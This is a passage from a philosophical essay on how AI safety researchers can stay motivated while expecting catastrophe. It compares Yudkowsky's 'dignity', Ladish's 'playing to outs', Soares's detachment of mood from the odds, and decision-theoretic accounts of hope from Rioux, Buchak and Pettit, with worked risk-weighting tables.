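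Changing the goal has drawbacks as well. The alignment researcher Alex Turner accepted Yudkowsky's pessimism for the sake of argument but rejected his remedy. Turner imagines that your mother is starving inside a professionally secured vault and you are not a burglar. Someone advises you not to expect to open the door, and to look for "dignified" plans, meaning plans that would work if the installers had made a mistake. Turner thinks you would do better to look for a plan that gets her out, while remembering that you will probably fail. He thinks you would be more likely to find even the dignified plans that way. He quotes Yudkowsky's earlier warning that anyone who only wants to *try* to make a million dollars can buy a lottery ticket and stop there.

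Yudkowsky could reply that researchers earn dignity points only for improving humanity's odds, so effort alone earns nothing. But nobody can measure the improvement, so a researcher has to judge it herself, and she might find it easier to convince herself that she has slightly improved those odds than that she has opened a vault.

Turner also asked why expecting a catastrophe meant he had to be glum. He thought that retreating to spend the last ten years with family and friends would give up any chance to use a lucky breakthrough. He wanted people to train more researchers, build better institutions and have fun together, since good plans look much the same in a probably doomed world as in a hopeful one. That is true of general preparation, such as learning machine learning, but less so of choosing between particular projects.

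### Playing to outs, and defiance

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022) takes its alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. Good players who are far behind look for their "outs", the draws by either player that would still let them win. They plan for one of those draws, even if it's unlikely, rather than trying to lose by less, which would still be a loss. For AI safety, Ladish thinks this could mean spending most of one's time looking for outs, such as a new approach to alignment or a way to slow the race between developers.

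Ladish thinks that he and Yudkowsky recommend the same strategy and differ only in mindset. "Dying with dignity" makes him think of a terminally ill patient who has accepted death, and he finds that demotivating. He enjoys thinking about a glorious future, which helps him get up in the morning, and he sees no conflict between hope and long odds. He has substantial hope without optimism, because a good player knows that she loses in most of the ways the game could go.

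The strategies differ slightly if Yudkowsky's log-odds score is taken literally. A card player cares only about winning, so she would take the gamble with a 0.55 percent chance over the sure 0.5 percent, as expected value recommends. On this point, Ladish's metaphor is a better guide than log-odds. But a Magic player knows which cards exist, whereas a safety researcher may mistake a plan that can't work for an out. Ladish acknowledges this risk and tells people who can't find a real out to keep looking.

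Ladish pictures a glorious future while keeping in mind that success is unlikely. Picturing such a future might not suit everyone, since pleasant fantasies lowered students' energy in Kappes and Oettingen's experiments, though that result may not apply as well to people who also keep the odds in mind.

The angriest response to Yudkowsky's post came from a pseudonymous commenter, AI_WAIFU, who opened with an obscenity. AI_WAIFU objected that aiming for dignity feels like giving up, and that nobody would fight as hard for it as for a future they wanted, but didn't dispute the odds. AI_WAIFU planned to think carefully about the next move, put on some anime soundtracks and get to work.

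There is a lot of hope in AI_WAIFU's stance, though people usually describe it as defiance. AI_WAIFU pictured a future self who had faced the end of the world, survived, and built a utopia. Bovens thinks this kind of mental imagery is part of what makes hope substantial. So if AI_WAIFU's attitude keeps people working, that doesn't show they can do without hope.

Soares, now MIRI's president, describes a defiance that depends less on the future. In *Replacing Guilt*, his series of essays on motivation, he compares it to the reflex of someone who resists an authority figure, except that this defiance responds to "the state of a broken world". A person can have this reflex without imagining that the world will be fixed. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post went further and quoted Isaac Asimov, who wrote that the good fight has its own values even if it must end in defeat.

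A person who thinks fighting is worthwhile whatever happens, though, may keep fighting after her work has become useless. Another commenter imagined someone who decides early in life to build a time machine, grows increasingly pessimistic about it, and can't bring himself to give up because so much is at stake, even though he would do better to invent a flying car. A safety researcher needs a stance that keeps her working through a bad month but lets her drop a project that can't help.

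### Keeping one's mood out of it

Soares has also argued that people don't have to feel worse when the odds get worse. He imagines that everyone has a "grim-o-meter" with about seven to twelve settings. He would use it only for the task at hand, getting grimmer when the work gets harder and relaxing when there is time to rest, so that a person can look at everything wrong with the world and then enjoy a picnic. Many people think they should turn it up when they hear bad news about the world, like a film detective who gets grimmer as a kidnapped child's danger grows. Soares thinks a device with so few settings can't track the lives of billions of people, and that anyone who tried to use it that way would be stuck at maximum.

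This advice fits the evidence on scope insensitivity. If the researcher's feelings don't grow with the stakes, she can learn little about the stakes from her mood, so she loses little by disconnecting the two. In *Dark, Not Colorless*, Soares goes further and tells readers to become unable to despair and to "let go of dreams of total victory".

Detaching a researcher's mood from the odds would help with the problem Calhoun describes, in which people lose heart because their efforts feel wasted. It would help less with present bias. A researcher who feels calm about the end of the world may still read the news instead of finishing her experiment, because calm doesn't make the experiment more rewarding today. The advice is compatible with hope, since Ladish says he has detached his own grim-o-meter and still hopes for a wonderful future.

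Bensinger liked both Yudkowsky's post and AI_WAIFU's reply. He thought Yudkowsky was trying to keep people in touch with reality, while AI_WAIFU was trying to keep them motivated. He thought each approach would suit some people and harm others, so he advised people to try different attitudes and keep whichever worked for them, since they know themselves best.

The comments on Yudkowsky's post support his point about how much people vary. One reader said the post had finally persuaded him to try to solve alignment, because he realized that the experts had no plan. Another said it had brought him to tears. A reader with attention problems found the thought that his family would die soon more motivating. But these readers were describing how they felt soon after reading the post, so their comments don't show how long they went on working.

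Bensinger's advice is also hard to follow well. The 80-second summary suggests that everyone try Yudkowsky's mindset for an hour or two, which is long enough to find out whether it's upsetting but not whether it would last through five years of research. If the researcher tries dignity during a good month and hope during a bad one, she may credit dignity with a difference that neither caused. She could learn more by switching between them several times and recording what she got done.

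### What pessimists and developers have said since

MIRI's leaders started a large research effort in 2017 and largely abandoned it in 2020, because Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it. In early 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its leaders still thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. But they had "a glimmer of hope" that governments might agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, because the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than expected.

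When MIRI's leaders write about hope here, they mostly mean their estimate of a plan's chances. They moved effort from research to policy because policy had come to look more promising, though they thought it would probably fail too. An expected-value calculation could have recommended the same move, but it doesn't explain why they kept looking for a new plan between 2020 and 2023, when they had none they believed in. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone, but that people could prepare for a miracle, by which he meant a surprise that proved part of his view wrong.

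In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares brought their warning to a wider public with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Yet the publisher's description says it's "not too late to change course", and one chapter title ends with "There's Hope". Ethics Unwrapped, an educational programme at the University of Texas, published a discussion of the book. Its writers couldn't judge whether everyone would die, but they were less optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that people could delay superhuman AI everywhere. So someone can be less sure than Yudkowsky that the danger is real and also less hopeful about stopping it.

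The book's tone is very different from the 2022 post's, perhaps because it has different readers. Many of the post's readers already worked on AI safety and were in danger of giving up. The book asks the public to start demanding a halt to AI development, which few people will do if they think a halt is impossible.

In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Yudkowsky gives three reasons other than hope for why he hasn't gone mad. As a novelist, he finds it a cliché for a character to go insane because the world is ending. He doesn't want to make the end of the world a story about himself. And he simply decides to stay sane.

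He illustrates this decision with a trick for getting out of bed. He imagines himself getting up in a few moments, then lets the image turn into movement. The image feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, so he isn't lying to himself. The example might answer Rioux's doubt about whether Calhoun's sense of a successful future could have definite content without being a belief. However, he can plan to get up because getting up is under his control. The researcher could use the trick to start tomorrow's experiment, but she can't plan humanity's survival in the same way.

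One commenter objected that staying sane also requires knowing what to do. People who found meaning in leaving a mark on a lasting world may have no idea how to live if the world won't last. Someone replied that staying still and dying quietly is already better than going crazy, and that people can switch to a better plan when they think of one. Even if that's true, a person who follows this plan isn't doing any AI safety work. Yudkowsky's methods are for avoiding a breakdown, and a researcher who avoids one still needs motivation to work.

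Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, said in 2024 that fear can motivate people but is not enough, and that "we need hope as well" (quoted in EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*). He wanted an inspiring picture of the future that would persuade people to stop squabbling and face the problem together. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he described powerful AI as a turbulent rite of passage and said it was deeply unclear whether society was mature enough for it. He also called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he is optimistic, but only if AI leaders and governments are candid with the public and take the threats more seriously.

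Even if Amodei is right that fear isn't enough, something other than hope could supply the rest of the motivation. In the climate experiments by van Zomeren and colleagues, anger and the sense of contributing predicted people's intentions better than hope did. Amodei is also more optimistic than Yudkowsky, and it is easier to hope when the odds look good. He leads a company that is building the technology, so he has an interest in people feeling hopeful about it, though this doesn't make him wrong about what motivates them.

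*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a 2025 LessWrong essay, shows how someone can give up one hope and keep another. Its writer, a new parent who thinks the world is doomed, treats what to believe, do, pay attention to and feel as separate questions. The writer's wife told their infant daughter in a letter that they might not be able to offer her a good world, "But I hope we can offer you a good childhood." The parents can hope for this without thinking that humanity will survive, and whether it comes true depends largely on them.

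### Whether it has to be hope

Some people evidently can keep working without much hope that humanity will survive. In 2022 Yudkowsky told people not to get their hopes up, and three years later he had co-written a book and was still campaigning. In 2014, according to a newspaper's paraphrase, Soares put the chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at 5 percent. After a conference in Puerto Rico where important people seemed willing to cooperate, he thought success at least 10 percent likely. He became more pessimistic again when they didn't live up to his expectations, but he stayed at MIRI throughout.

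These cases count against Chignell's conjecture that even very good people can't carry on without hope. But both men are well known for this work, have spent much of their adult lives on it and have colleagues who share their views. They regularly get attention and company from it, whatever they think of humanity's chances. An unknown researcher working alone may find it much harder to carry on as they do.

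Whether they do without hope also depends on what hope is. They hope in the standard sense, because they want humanity to survive and think it possible. Yudkowsky even prepares for a miracle, and Martin counts planning around a small chance among the activities that make up substantial hope. Yudkowsky looks less hopeful on Bovens's account, since he tells people not to attach their emotions to survival and doesn't recommend imagining it. His example shows that a person can keep working on AI safety without setting her heart on humanity's survival, but not that people can do without every kind of substantial hope.

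The people who proposed these stances all thought that they or their readers needed something besides the calculation. This is weak evidence that everyone does, because someone motivated by the calculation alone has little reason to write an essay about coping with likely catastrophe. One reader endorsed Yudkowsky's attitude because they thought it came close to maximizing expected value. But reminding people who struggle how much is at stake seems to help little, since nearly everyone in these discussions already had the stakes in mind.

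Hope is therefore probably one of several stances that can work, and which one a person needs depends on what is stopping her. If she keeps putting off dull tasks, dignity points might help, provided she can tell when she has earned them. If bad news upsets her for days, she might do better to stop letting her mood depend on it. Playing to outs suits someone who has stopped looking for new ideas, and of these stances it most clearly keeps hope.

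These stances may be no easier to adopt than hope. A student who can't make herself hopeful may also be unable to decide to stay sane. Yudkowsky doubts that more than a few people can reproduce his methods for staying sane, and he published them only because a colleague asked him to.

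## Hope as a way of weighing a small chance of a great good

Hope, dignity and defiance might all help the researcher do what she already has most reason to do. That doesn't challenge the choice reading, which says that hope never changes which option is rational. Catherine Rioux thinks hope can change which option is rational.

Rioux's main example is Gabriel and Jules, two novelists who want success equally and agree about their chances. After two years of writing with no other work, Jules decides to look for a job, while Gabriel revises his rejected manuscript and sends it out again. She thinks both are being rational.

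Gabriel may simply want success more. Adrienne Martin argues that fantasies can strengthen a desire by revealing new reasons for it. For example, a writer who is trying to get pregnant might picture herself working on the porch beside a sleeping baby and realize that motherhood could enrich her books. Rioux uses a second pair, Tony and Emily, to argue that the person who keeps going needn't have the stronger desire. Their son disappeared eight years ago on a family holiday in France. Tony is still searching and Emily has stopped, but both may want their son back so badly that no fantasy could make them want it more.

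Rioux's own explanation is that people choosing under uncertainty want both an option that might go very well and one that is very likely to go fairly well. Someone who hopes thinks more about how good success would be and less about how unlikely it is, and so gives priority to the option that might go very well. Rioux compares this to differences in how people form beliefs. A person who mainly wants to avoid errors needs more evidence to believe something than a person who mainly wants to learn as many truths as possible, and both can be reasonable.

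### Hopeful and cautious weights

To make this precise, Rioux uses risk-weighted expected utility theory, which Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, illustrates with a choice between two jobs. A person's dull but stable job is worth 4 to him. A start-up would be worth at least 1, with an 80 percent chance of at least 4, a 30 percent chance of at least 6, and a 1 percent chance of 7. One way to calculate its expected value is to start with the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the chance of getting it:

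1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01

By expected value, he should just about join the start-up. Buchak's theory adds one step, which is to put each probability through a risk function, *r*, before multiplying. For outcomes worth *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃, from worst to best, the value of a gamble is

*u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*p*₃) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂)

where *p*₂ is the chance of getting at least *u*₂, and *p*₃ is the chance of getting *u*₃. The function has to leave 0 and 1 as they are, and it can't give a larger chance less weight than a smaller one. If it leaves every probability as it is, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might square the probabilities, which makes the start-up worth 3.10, so he keeps his job. A venturesome person might take their square roots, which makes it worth 4.88.

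Buchak thinks all three people can be rational. After judging how good and how likely each outcome is, a person still needs a way to combine these into a single value for the gamble, and she sees no special reason why that value has to be the average.

Now suppose persevering gives each novelist a 10 percent chance of something worth 100 and a 90 percent chance of nothing, while stopping gives him a sure 15.

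| How he weighs a probability *p* | Value of persevering | Value of stopping | What he should do | Chance of success above which he should persevere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value: *p* | 10 | 15 | Stop | 15% |
| Hopeful: square root of *p* | 31.6 | 15 | Persevere | 2.25% |
| Cautious: *p* squared | 1 | 15 | Stop | 38.7% |

If Gabriel takes square roots and Jules doesn't, they should choose differently even though they agree on every value and probability. If the chance of success were only 0.1 percent, persevering would be worth 3.2 to Gabriel, and he should stop too. Rioux accepts this and writes that practical hope is not "a panacea".

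However, the limit depends on the size of the prize. If success were worth 1,000, persevering at 0.1 percent would be worth 31.6 again. A lottery ticket with one chance in 100 million of winning $100 million has an expected value of $1. Someone who takes the square root of the probability and values every extra dollar equally should be willing to pay almost $10,000 for it.

Buchak can criticize such a person because she distinguishes rational attitudes to risk, which only have to be coherent, from reasonable ones. Someone who never drives for fear of an accident may be coherent but gives the worst case too much weight, and someone who pays thousands of dollars for a $1 ticket surely gives too much to the best case. Rioux adds that hope becomes unreasonable when it gets in the way of a person's goals as a whole. Neither gives an exact limit, so the square root is best taken as an illustration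 of hopeful weighting rather than a recommendation.

### What the weights do to AI safety work

The researcher could apply the hopeful weighting to either of two gambles, with very different results. One is her own contribution, a one-in-ten-million chance of saving eight billion people. Taking the square root of that probability makes her career worth about 2.5 million lives instead of 800, which overvalues it in the same way as the lottery ticket.

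The other gamble is over what happens to humanity. If the chance of survival is 10 percent without her and 10.00001 percent with her, she can weigh each chance and take the difference. Her career is then worth about 1,265 lives, a much smaller increase. This seems the better calculation for someone who cares about whether people survive and not about who saves them.

The table below uses this second method, assuming that her career adds one in ten million to the chance of survival, whatever that chance is.

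| Odds of survival | Expected lives saved | Value with hopeful weights | Value with cautious weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 | 420 | 1,440 |
| 50% | 800 | 570 | 800 |
| 10% | 800 | 1,265 | 160 |
| 1% | 800 | 4,000 | 16 |

Hope makes safety work more attractive to pessimists, who expect disaster and see the work as a small chance of preventing it, and less attractive to optimists, who expect humanity to survive and see the work as insurance against an unlikely disaster. Caution has the opposite effect on each group.

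Rioux's account is difficult to apply here. She thinks only practical hope, the hope of bringing something about through one's own efforts, changes how a person weighs her options. She contrasts it with Bess's hope that the cancer drug will work, which may help Bess cope but isn't a hope about what she can achieve. The researcher's hope that humanity survives is closer to Bess's, since the researcher can hardly affect the outcome. Her hope of making the difference herself is practical, but weighing that hope produces the figure of 2.5 million lives. Rioux's account might fit better if the hope belonged to the whole field, whose members could reasonably hope to save humanity together.

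The weights also don't affect her choice between safety projects if survival is all she cares about. Of her two earlier job offers, the safe one raises the overall chance of survival slightly more than the long shot does. Humanity either survives or doesn't, so any risk function that always gives a larger chance more weight favors the safe job. Hope can make the long shot the better choice only if she cares about the size of her own contribution for its own sake. But hope can still affect whether she should do safety work or something with a more certain benefit.

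### Looking away from the odds

Cheshire Calhoun rejected the idea that hope consists partly in staying focused on the hoped-for outcome. She thinks a person who does this will ignore discouraging news and so miss evidence that they should stop.

Rioux replies that someone can think less about the odds without becoming insensitive to them. A hopeful person can still make contingency plans and reconsider when the news is bad enough. Rioux admits that this balance is hard to keep and that some people won't manage it. She compares hopeful people to those who persevere because they demand especially strong evidence before concluding that they will fail. That habit can also make someone overconfident, but often doesn't.

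Her account gives hopeful people a reason to keep track of the odds. With the numbers above, Gabriel should carry on if his chance is 3 percent and stop if it is 2 percent, so he needs a fairly good idea of which it is. Whether people can do this while dwelling on success is a psychological question. Dolan (2023), in *New research suggests there is a dark side of hope*, reports a study in which more hopeful people tended more to hold on to losing stocks. They may have missed the evidence against those stocks, as Calhoun would expect. Or they may have known the odds and given extra weight to the chance of a recovery, as Rioux's account allows. We would need to know how likely they thought a recovery was to tell which explanation is right.

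### Whether the extra weight is rational

Defenders of expected utility think Gabriel is making a mistake, and a small change to his case helps explain why. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that his aunt will leave him an inheritance, which would give him a life worth 100 whether he perseveres or stops. If she doesn't, his options are the same as before.

Before he knows about the legacy, persevering gives him a 55 percent chance of 100, which is worth 74.2 with hopeful weights. Stopping gives him at least 15 and a 50 percent chance of 100, which is worth 75.1, so he should plan to stop. Then he hears that he won't get the legacy. Persevering is now worth 31.6 and stopping is worth 15, so he should persevere. But by the sure-thing principle, the possibility of the legacy shouldn't affect his choice, because if it came he would have the same life either way. Someone who goes by expected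 value always obeys this principle, and would stop in both cases.

Buchak's supporters can point out that ordinary people break this principle too. *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) describes the best-known example, the Allais paradox. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Expected utility can't fit both preferences, whatever values we assign to the prizes. But if someone values $5 million twice as much as $1 million, squaring the probabilities produces both preferences.

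This is better evidence for caution than for hope, because it shows people giving extra weight to a small chance of ending up with nothing. Expected utility theory can also explain it if we count regret as part of the outcome, since people who turned down a sure million and won nothing would regret it bitterly. Gabriel and Jules might likewise differ in how much they would regret giving up. If Gabriel would never forgive himself for it, stopping is worth less than 15 to him, and he may be right to persevere by expected value alone. Rioux stipulates that the two men's relevant desires match, but this would be hard to establish about two real people.

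Rioux also needs to change Buchak's theory. Buchak originally assumed that each person has a single attitude to risk, so someone who is willing to take risks with her career should also be willing to take them with health insurance. Rioux finds this implausible, since the same person may dwell on the odds of recovering from a sports injury and hardly think about the odds of succeeding at work. She would let the risk function vary between parts of life. That seems more realistic, but it makes the theory easier to abuse, because a person could adopt whichever weighting favours what she already wanted to do.

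### Taking chances with other people's lives

Gabriel is gambling mostly with his own future. Buchak thinks people should be more careful when they choose for others. In her example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly ease a pulled muscle. He could reasonably choose either for himself, but if you don't know his attitude to risk, Buchak thinks you should choose ice.

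Buchak's general rule when choosing for someone else is to use that person's attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She reasons that people who end up badly off because of your choice are owed a stronger justification than people who end up well off, and "It might have been a spasm" is a poor justification to give someone in agony. She continued this line of thought in a conference talk in July (Buchak 2026), arguing that making a risky choice for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among people.

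If this rule applies to AI safety, the researcher can't use her own hope to decide what humanity's survival is worth. According to Mogensen, Buchak puts the limit of reasonable caution near caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. One risk function that matches this limit raises probabilities to the power of about 2.6. If the chance of survival is 10 percent, the researcher's career would then be worth only about 50 lives. So a rule meant to protect people from danger would make it less worthwhile to protect them from extinction, because extinction is already likely. The shoulder example doesn't have this feature, and it is doubtful that people who will probably die would want others to be this cautious on their behalf.

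Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, rejects risk aversion in choices that affect other people's welfare. He thinks we should maximize their expected welfare, even if Buchak is right about choices people make for themselves. His view would return the value of the researcher's career to 800 lives and rule out hopeful weights as well as risk-averse ones.

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) draws a much stranger conclusion from caution. He considers a donor who could reduce the risk of extinction, increase it by funding a painless end to humanity, or do nothing. If humanity survives, its future will most likely be mediocre. There is one chance in 100,000 of a billion very happy years and one in ten million of a billion miserable ones, which would be as bad as the happy ones would be good. To maximize expected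 value, the donor should reduce the risk of extinction.

Pettigrew next raises the probabilities to the power of 1.5, which is less cautious than squaring them. The happy future is 100 times likelier than the miserable one, but the miserable one now counts nearly five times as much as the happy one. The donor should therefore help to end humanity. With square roots instead, the happy future would count more than 60,000 times as much as the miserable one. In this model, whether the donor should work for or against human survival can depend on how hopeful the donor is.

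Pettigrew also argues that a hopeful donor may not be free to follow her own attitude. He describes eight roped climbers whose leader must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch below the summit. She knows five would go on and three would turn back, and that if she falls, everyone will be badly hurt. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. He would give cautious people extra weight whenever a choice might harm them, though unlike Buchak, he wouldn't let a one-in-a-million chance that someone is very cautious settle the matter. Since most people are fairly cautious, he thinks this extra weight could require even a hopeful donor to favour extinction.

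He doesn't endorse that conclusion. He expects many readers to take it as proof that something is wrong with adding up happiness in this way, but he is agnostic himself. With the power of 1.5, the result reverses if the happy future is worth more than about two and a half times what he assumed, for instance because art and science have value beyond the pleasure they give. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* offers the more practical reply that a cautious person might do better to work directly on the risks humanity will face than to prevent them by ending humanity.

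Mogensen thinks Pettigrew misapplies the idea of respecting people's attitudes to risk. He imagines two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have the Allais preferences. One option gives Afryea the sure million and Beom-seok the 10 percent chance of $5 million. The other gives each of them the prospect they like less. He sets up the lotteries so that their combined winnings are the same under both options, whichever ticket comes up. Someone who applies a risk function to the total, as Pettigrew does, will be indifferent between the options, even though both people prefer the first. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) similarly objects that one way of extending Buchak's approach to groups leads to choices that everyone affected would reject.

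Mogensen concludes that respecting people means working out what each gamble is worth to each person before combining the results. That can't be done for people who might never exist, because they have no level of welfare in outcomes where they don't exist. So he doubts that respect for attitudes to risk has much bearing on the far future.

The people alive today exist regardless of what an AI safety researcher does, and her work gives each of them a slightly better chance of surviving. Both cautious and hopeful people should welcome that. A person's caution matters only if the researcher could have given some of them a more certain benefit instead.

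### Who would choose differently

If Gabriel's chance of success were 20 percent, persevering would be worth 20 by expected value and 44.7 with hopeful weights. He should persevere either way, so his hope makes no difference to what he should do. The same goes for a researcher who puts survival at 10 percent and whose calculation already favors safety work over some certain benefit. Hopeful weights make her work look better still. They could count against safety work only if she thought survival fairly likely (above 25 percent, if the weights are square roots of the probabilities), and the dispute isn't about people who think that.

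Hopeful weights can change the decision of a pessimist whose expected-value calculation favors donating over safety work. For the well-paid engineer who puts survival at 1 percent, a safety career does as much good in expectation as giving about $330,000 to buy malaria nets. Hopeful weights make the career worth five times as much, equivalent to giving about $1.6 million. If she could afford to give $500,000, expected value would favor donating and the hopeful weighting would favor safety work. But the people who would go without nets haven't agreed to her gamble, and neither Buchak's default of caution nor Snowden's rule would let her take it on their behalf.

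She has more freedom with her own prospects. If she is deciding whether to leave a secure career for research that will probably fail, and the question is which life she would rather have, she is in Gabriel's position. If Buchak is right that people may weigh their own prospects differently, the choice reading is false for such decisions, and her hope can make the research career rational for her when it would be irrational for a less hopeful colleague.

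## Hope as a source of commitments that survive bad news

Gabriel had to decide only once whether to send out his manuscript again, but a researcher on a five-year project gets reasons to reopen her decision almost every month. On the commitment reading, she doesn't need hope to stay, because she can stay committed just as well by expected-value reasoning. Philip Pettit disagrees, because he thinks that people who act on their honest estimates of the odds will often lose heart or waver, and that hope protects them from both.

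### Acting as if the odds were better

Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, starts with the common advice that if a builder quotes you $100,000 for work on your house, you should make all your other plans as if it will cost about $110,000. You can think the quote is probably accurate and still choose furniture you could afford if the work cost $110,000.

This precaution protects you from a bill you can't pay and keeps your plans steady. If timber gets cheaper, you don't upgrade the kitchen, so you don't have to downgrade it when the price goes back up. Decision theory could justify the same plans by treating an overspend as especially bad. But Pettit points out that people rarely know their own probabilities and preferences well enough to do the calculation, and its result would change whenever those did.

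Pettit thinks substantial hope is the counterpart of precaution. Someone who has it wants an outcome but thinks it so unlikely that she is in danger of giving up. To avoid that, she acts as if the outcome will happen, or at least has a good chance of happening, without changing her mind about the odds. Many people find a 10 percent chance of success depressing, and if they stop trying, the chance falls further. Pettit writes that by putting their hope in success, they can give it "the 10 percent chance it really has".

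On this account, hope can't raise the odds of success above what they are when the researcher works properly. If her project has a 10 percent chance when she works properly and a 6 percent chance when she is despondent, hope can raise its chance from 6 percent back to 10, but no higher.

Even optimists can benefit from the steadiness hope provides. With hope, someone whose estimated chance of success moves from 60 percent to 40 and back can keep working as though nothing had changed. Pettit calls this "cognitive resolve" and compares it with planning to go to the cinema tonight. Just as the plan keeps a person from reconsidering whenever she feels like doing something else, hope keeps her from reconsidering whenever her beliefs shift.

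Pettit denies that this is self-deception, because a hopeful person can openly admit what she is doing. She may ask her friends not to go through all the evidence against what she hopes for, but she knows that it exists. An AI safety researcher can't avoid much of the evidence against her technique, since part of her job is to find out whether it fails.

Pettit also grants that following the evidence might serve us best if we were like Mr Spock, the unemotional character in *Star Trek*. Hope in his sense is therefore a remedy for strong feelings and limited willpower. A defender of expected-value reasoning can accept this kind of hope as long as it does more good than harm.

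People may not be able to use this remedy when they most need it. *Hope and Agency* argues that the builder example makes it look too easy, because only money is at stake. Someone waiting in a hospital who believes a loved one's operation will probably fail can hardly decide to set that belief aside and plan for a recovery.

A mistake also has worse consequences for the researcher than for the homeowner. A homeowner who plans for $110,000 and pays $100,000 has $10,000 left over. A researcher who plans as if her 10 percent project will succeed may not prepare another one, which she will need nine times out of ten.

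### Assumptions that pile up

Yudkowsky's 2022 post about dying with dignity contains a warning that applies to Pettit's theory. He imagines a reader who has a clever scheme for saving the world and asks whether to act as if it will work, since everyone will die anyway if it can't. Yudkowsky says no, partly because people who do this rarely stop at one assumption. Whenever they meet another unpleasant fact, they say they are doomed if it's true, so they may as well assume it isn't.

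Suppose the researcher assumes that her technique will work on larger models, that companies will adopt it, that no rival will ignore it, and so on. The table shows the probability that all her assumptions are true, if each has the stated chance of being true when the earlier ones are.

| Number of assumptions | Each has a 50% chance | Each has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51.2% |
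| 5 | 3.1% | 32.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.7% |

After ten even-odds assumptions, she is planning for a situation that has about a one in a thousand chance of being real, although no single assumption was unlikely. A research programme that would raise the chance of survival by 50 percentage points in that situation, and do nothing otherwise, raises the overall chance by about 0.05 points. A programme that adds only 0.1 points in the world she actually expects would do twice as much good.

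Yudkowsky says that if expected utility ever justified risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could make only one such assumption. It would be more accurate to say that she has to keep track of how improbable all her assumptions are together. A single assumption with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true reduces her chance of success about as much as ten independent assumptions with even odds.

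She can safely ignore the possibility that humanity is doomed whatever she does, because all her options do equally badly in that case, so leaving it out doesn't change which is best. But she would be wrong to ignore situations in which a different project would have helped.

Pettit's hopeful person differs slightly from Yudkowsky's schemer, who makes his assumption to justify choosing the scheme. The researcher could choose her project using honest odds and only then act as if it will succeed, to keep her spirits up. But honest odds also matter for the choices she makes after she starts, such as whom to hire, what to test next and what to tell a company that wants to use her technique.

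Lara Buchak makes a similar point about religious and everyday faith in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?* (2012). She rejects the idea that having faith in something means acting as if you were certain of it. Someone who did that would risk $1 million on a bet to win a penny. She would also have to lie about how sure she was, because answering a question is an action too. Pettit's hopeful person can avoid the second problem because she admits the real odds. To avoid the first, she must act on her hopeful assumption only where doing so is harmless, and she needs the real odds to judge that.

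### Committing without pretending

Adrienne Martin objects to Pettit that hopeful people don't normally pretend. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes her objection, they don't see themselves as acting as if the chances were higher. They take the chances as they are and think them good enough to try. Cheshire Calhoun agrees.

Some philosophers would doubt that such a person is fully committed. Berislav Marušić argues that seriously deciding to do something difficult involves believing you will do it, even against the evidence, as long as success is up to you. On this view, a smoker who decides to quit but thinks she will probably relapse hasn't really decided.

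Rioux answers with the example of Betsy, who has failed at every attempt to become athletic and has decided to run a marathon. She believes neither that she will manage it nor that she won't. She tries several training plans, finds a running partner and hires an expensive coach. She might even save money for next year's race in case she misses this one. It would be odd to call her half-hearted. Rioux adds that people who are sure of succeeding may skip such precautions. For example, someone giving up coffee may keep his espresso machine because he is certain he can resist it.

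In the same way, an AI safety researcher can commit herself to finishing a project that she thinks will probably fail. She can ask a colleague to check on her every week, and arrange the work so that it produces something useful even if the main idea is wrong. But Betsy's goal depends almost entirely on whether she keeps trying, which is partly true of finishing a project but not of saving humanity.

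Martin's hopeful person has less protection from bad news than Pettit's, because she has to notice when the odds stop being good enough. But most bad news won't lower them that far. If the researcher thinks a 2 percent chance justifies her project, she needn't do anything when her estimate falls from 12 percent to 5. Someone who goes by expected value is steady for the same reason. If her project has twice the expected value of the best alternative, the news has to halve that value before she should leave. She will keep changing course only if her options are nearly equal, and then she loses little by choosing wrongly, apart from the time spent switching.

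### Refusing to look at more evidence

Another way to stay committed is to stop looking for reasons to reconsider. Decision theory seems to count against this, because the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers expected utility (expected value with each outcome measured by how much the person wants it). *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument back to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

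The proof is that a person who looks at the evidence can still do what she would have done without it, or switch if the evidence makes another option better. By her own estimate, she therefore does at least as well whatever the evidence turns out to be, and so at least as well on average.

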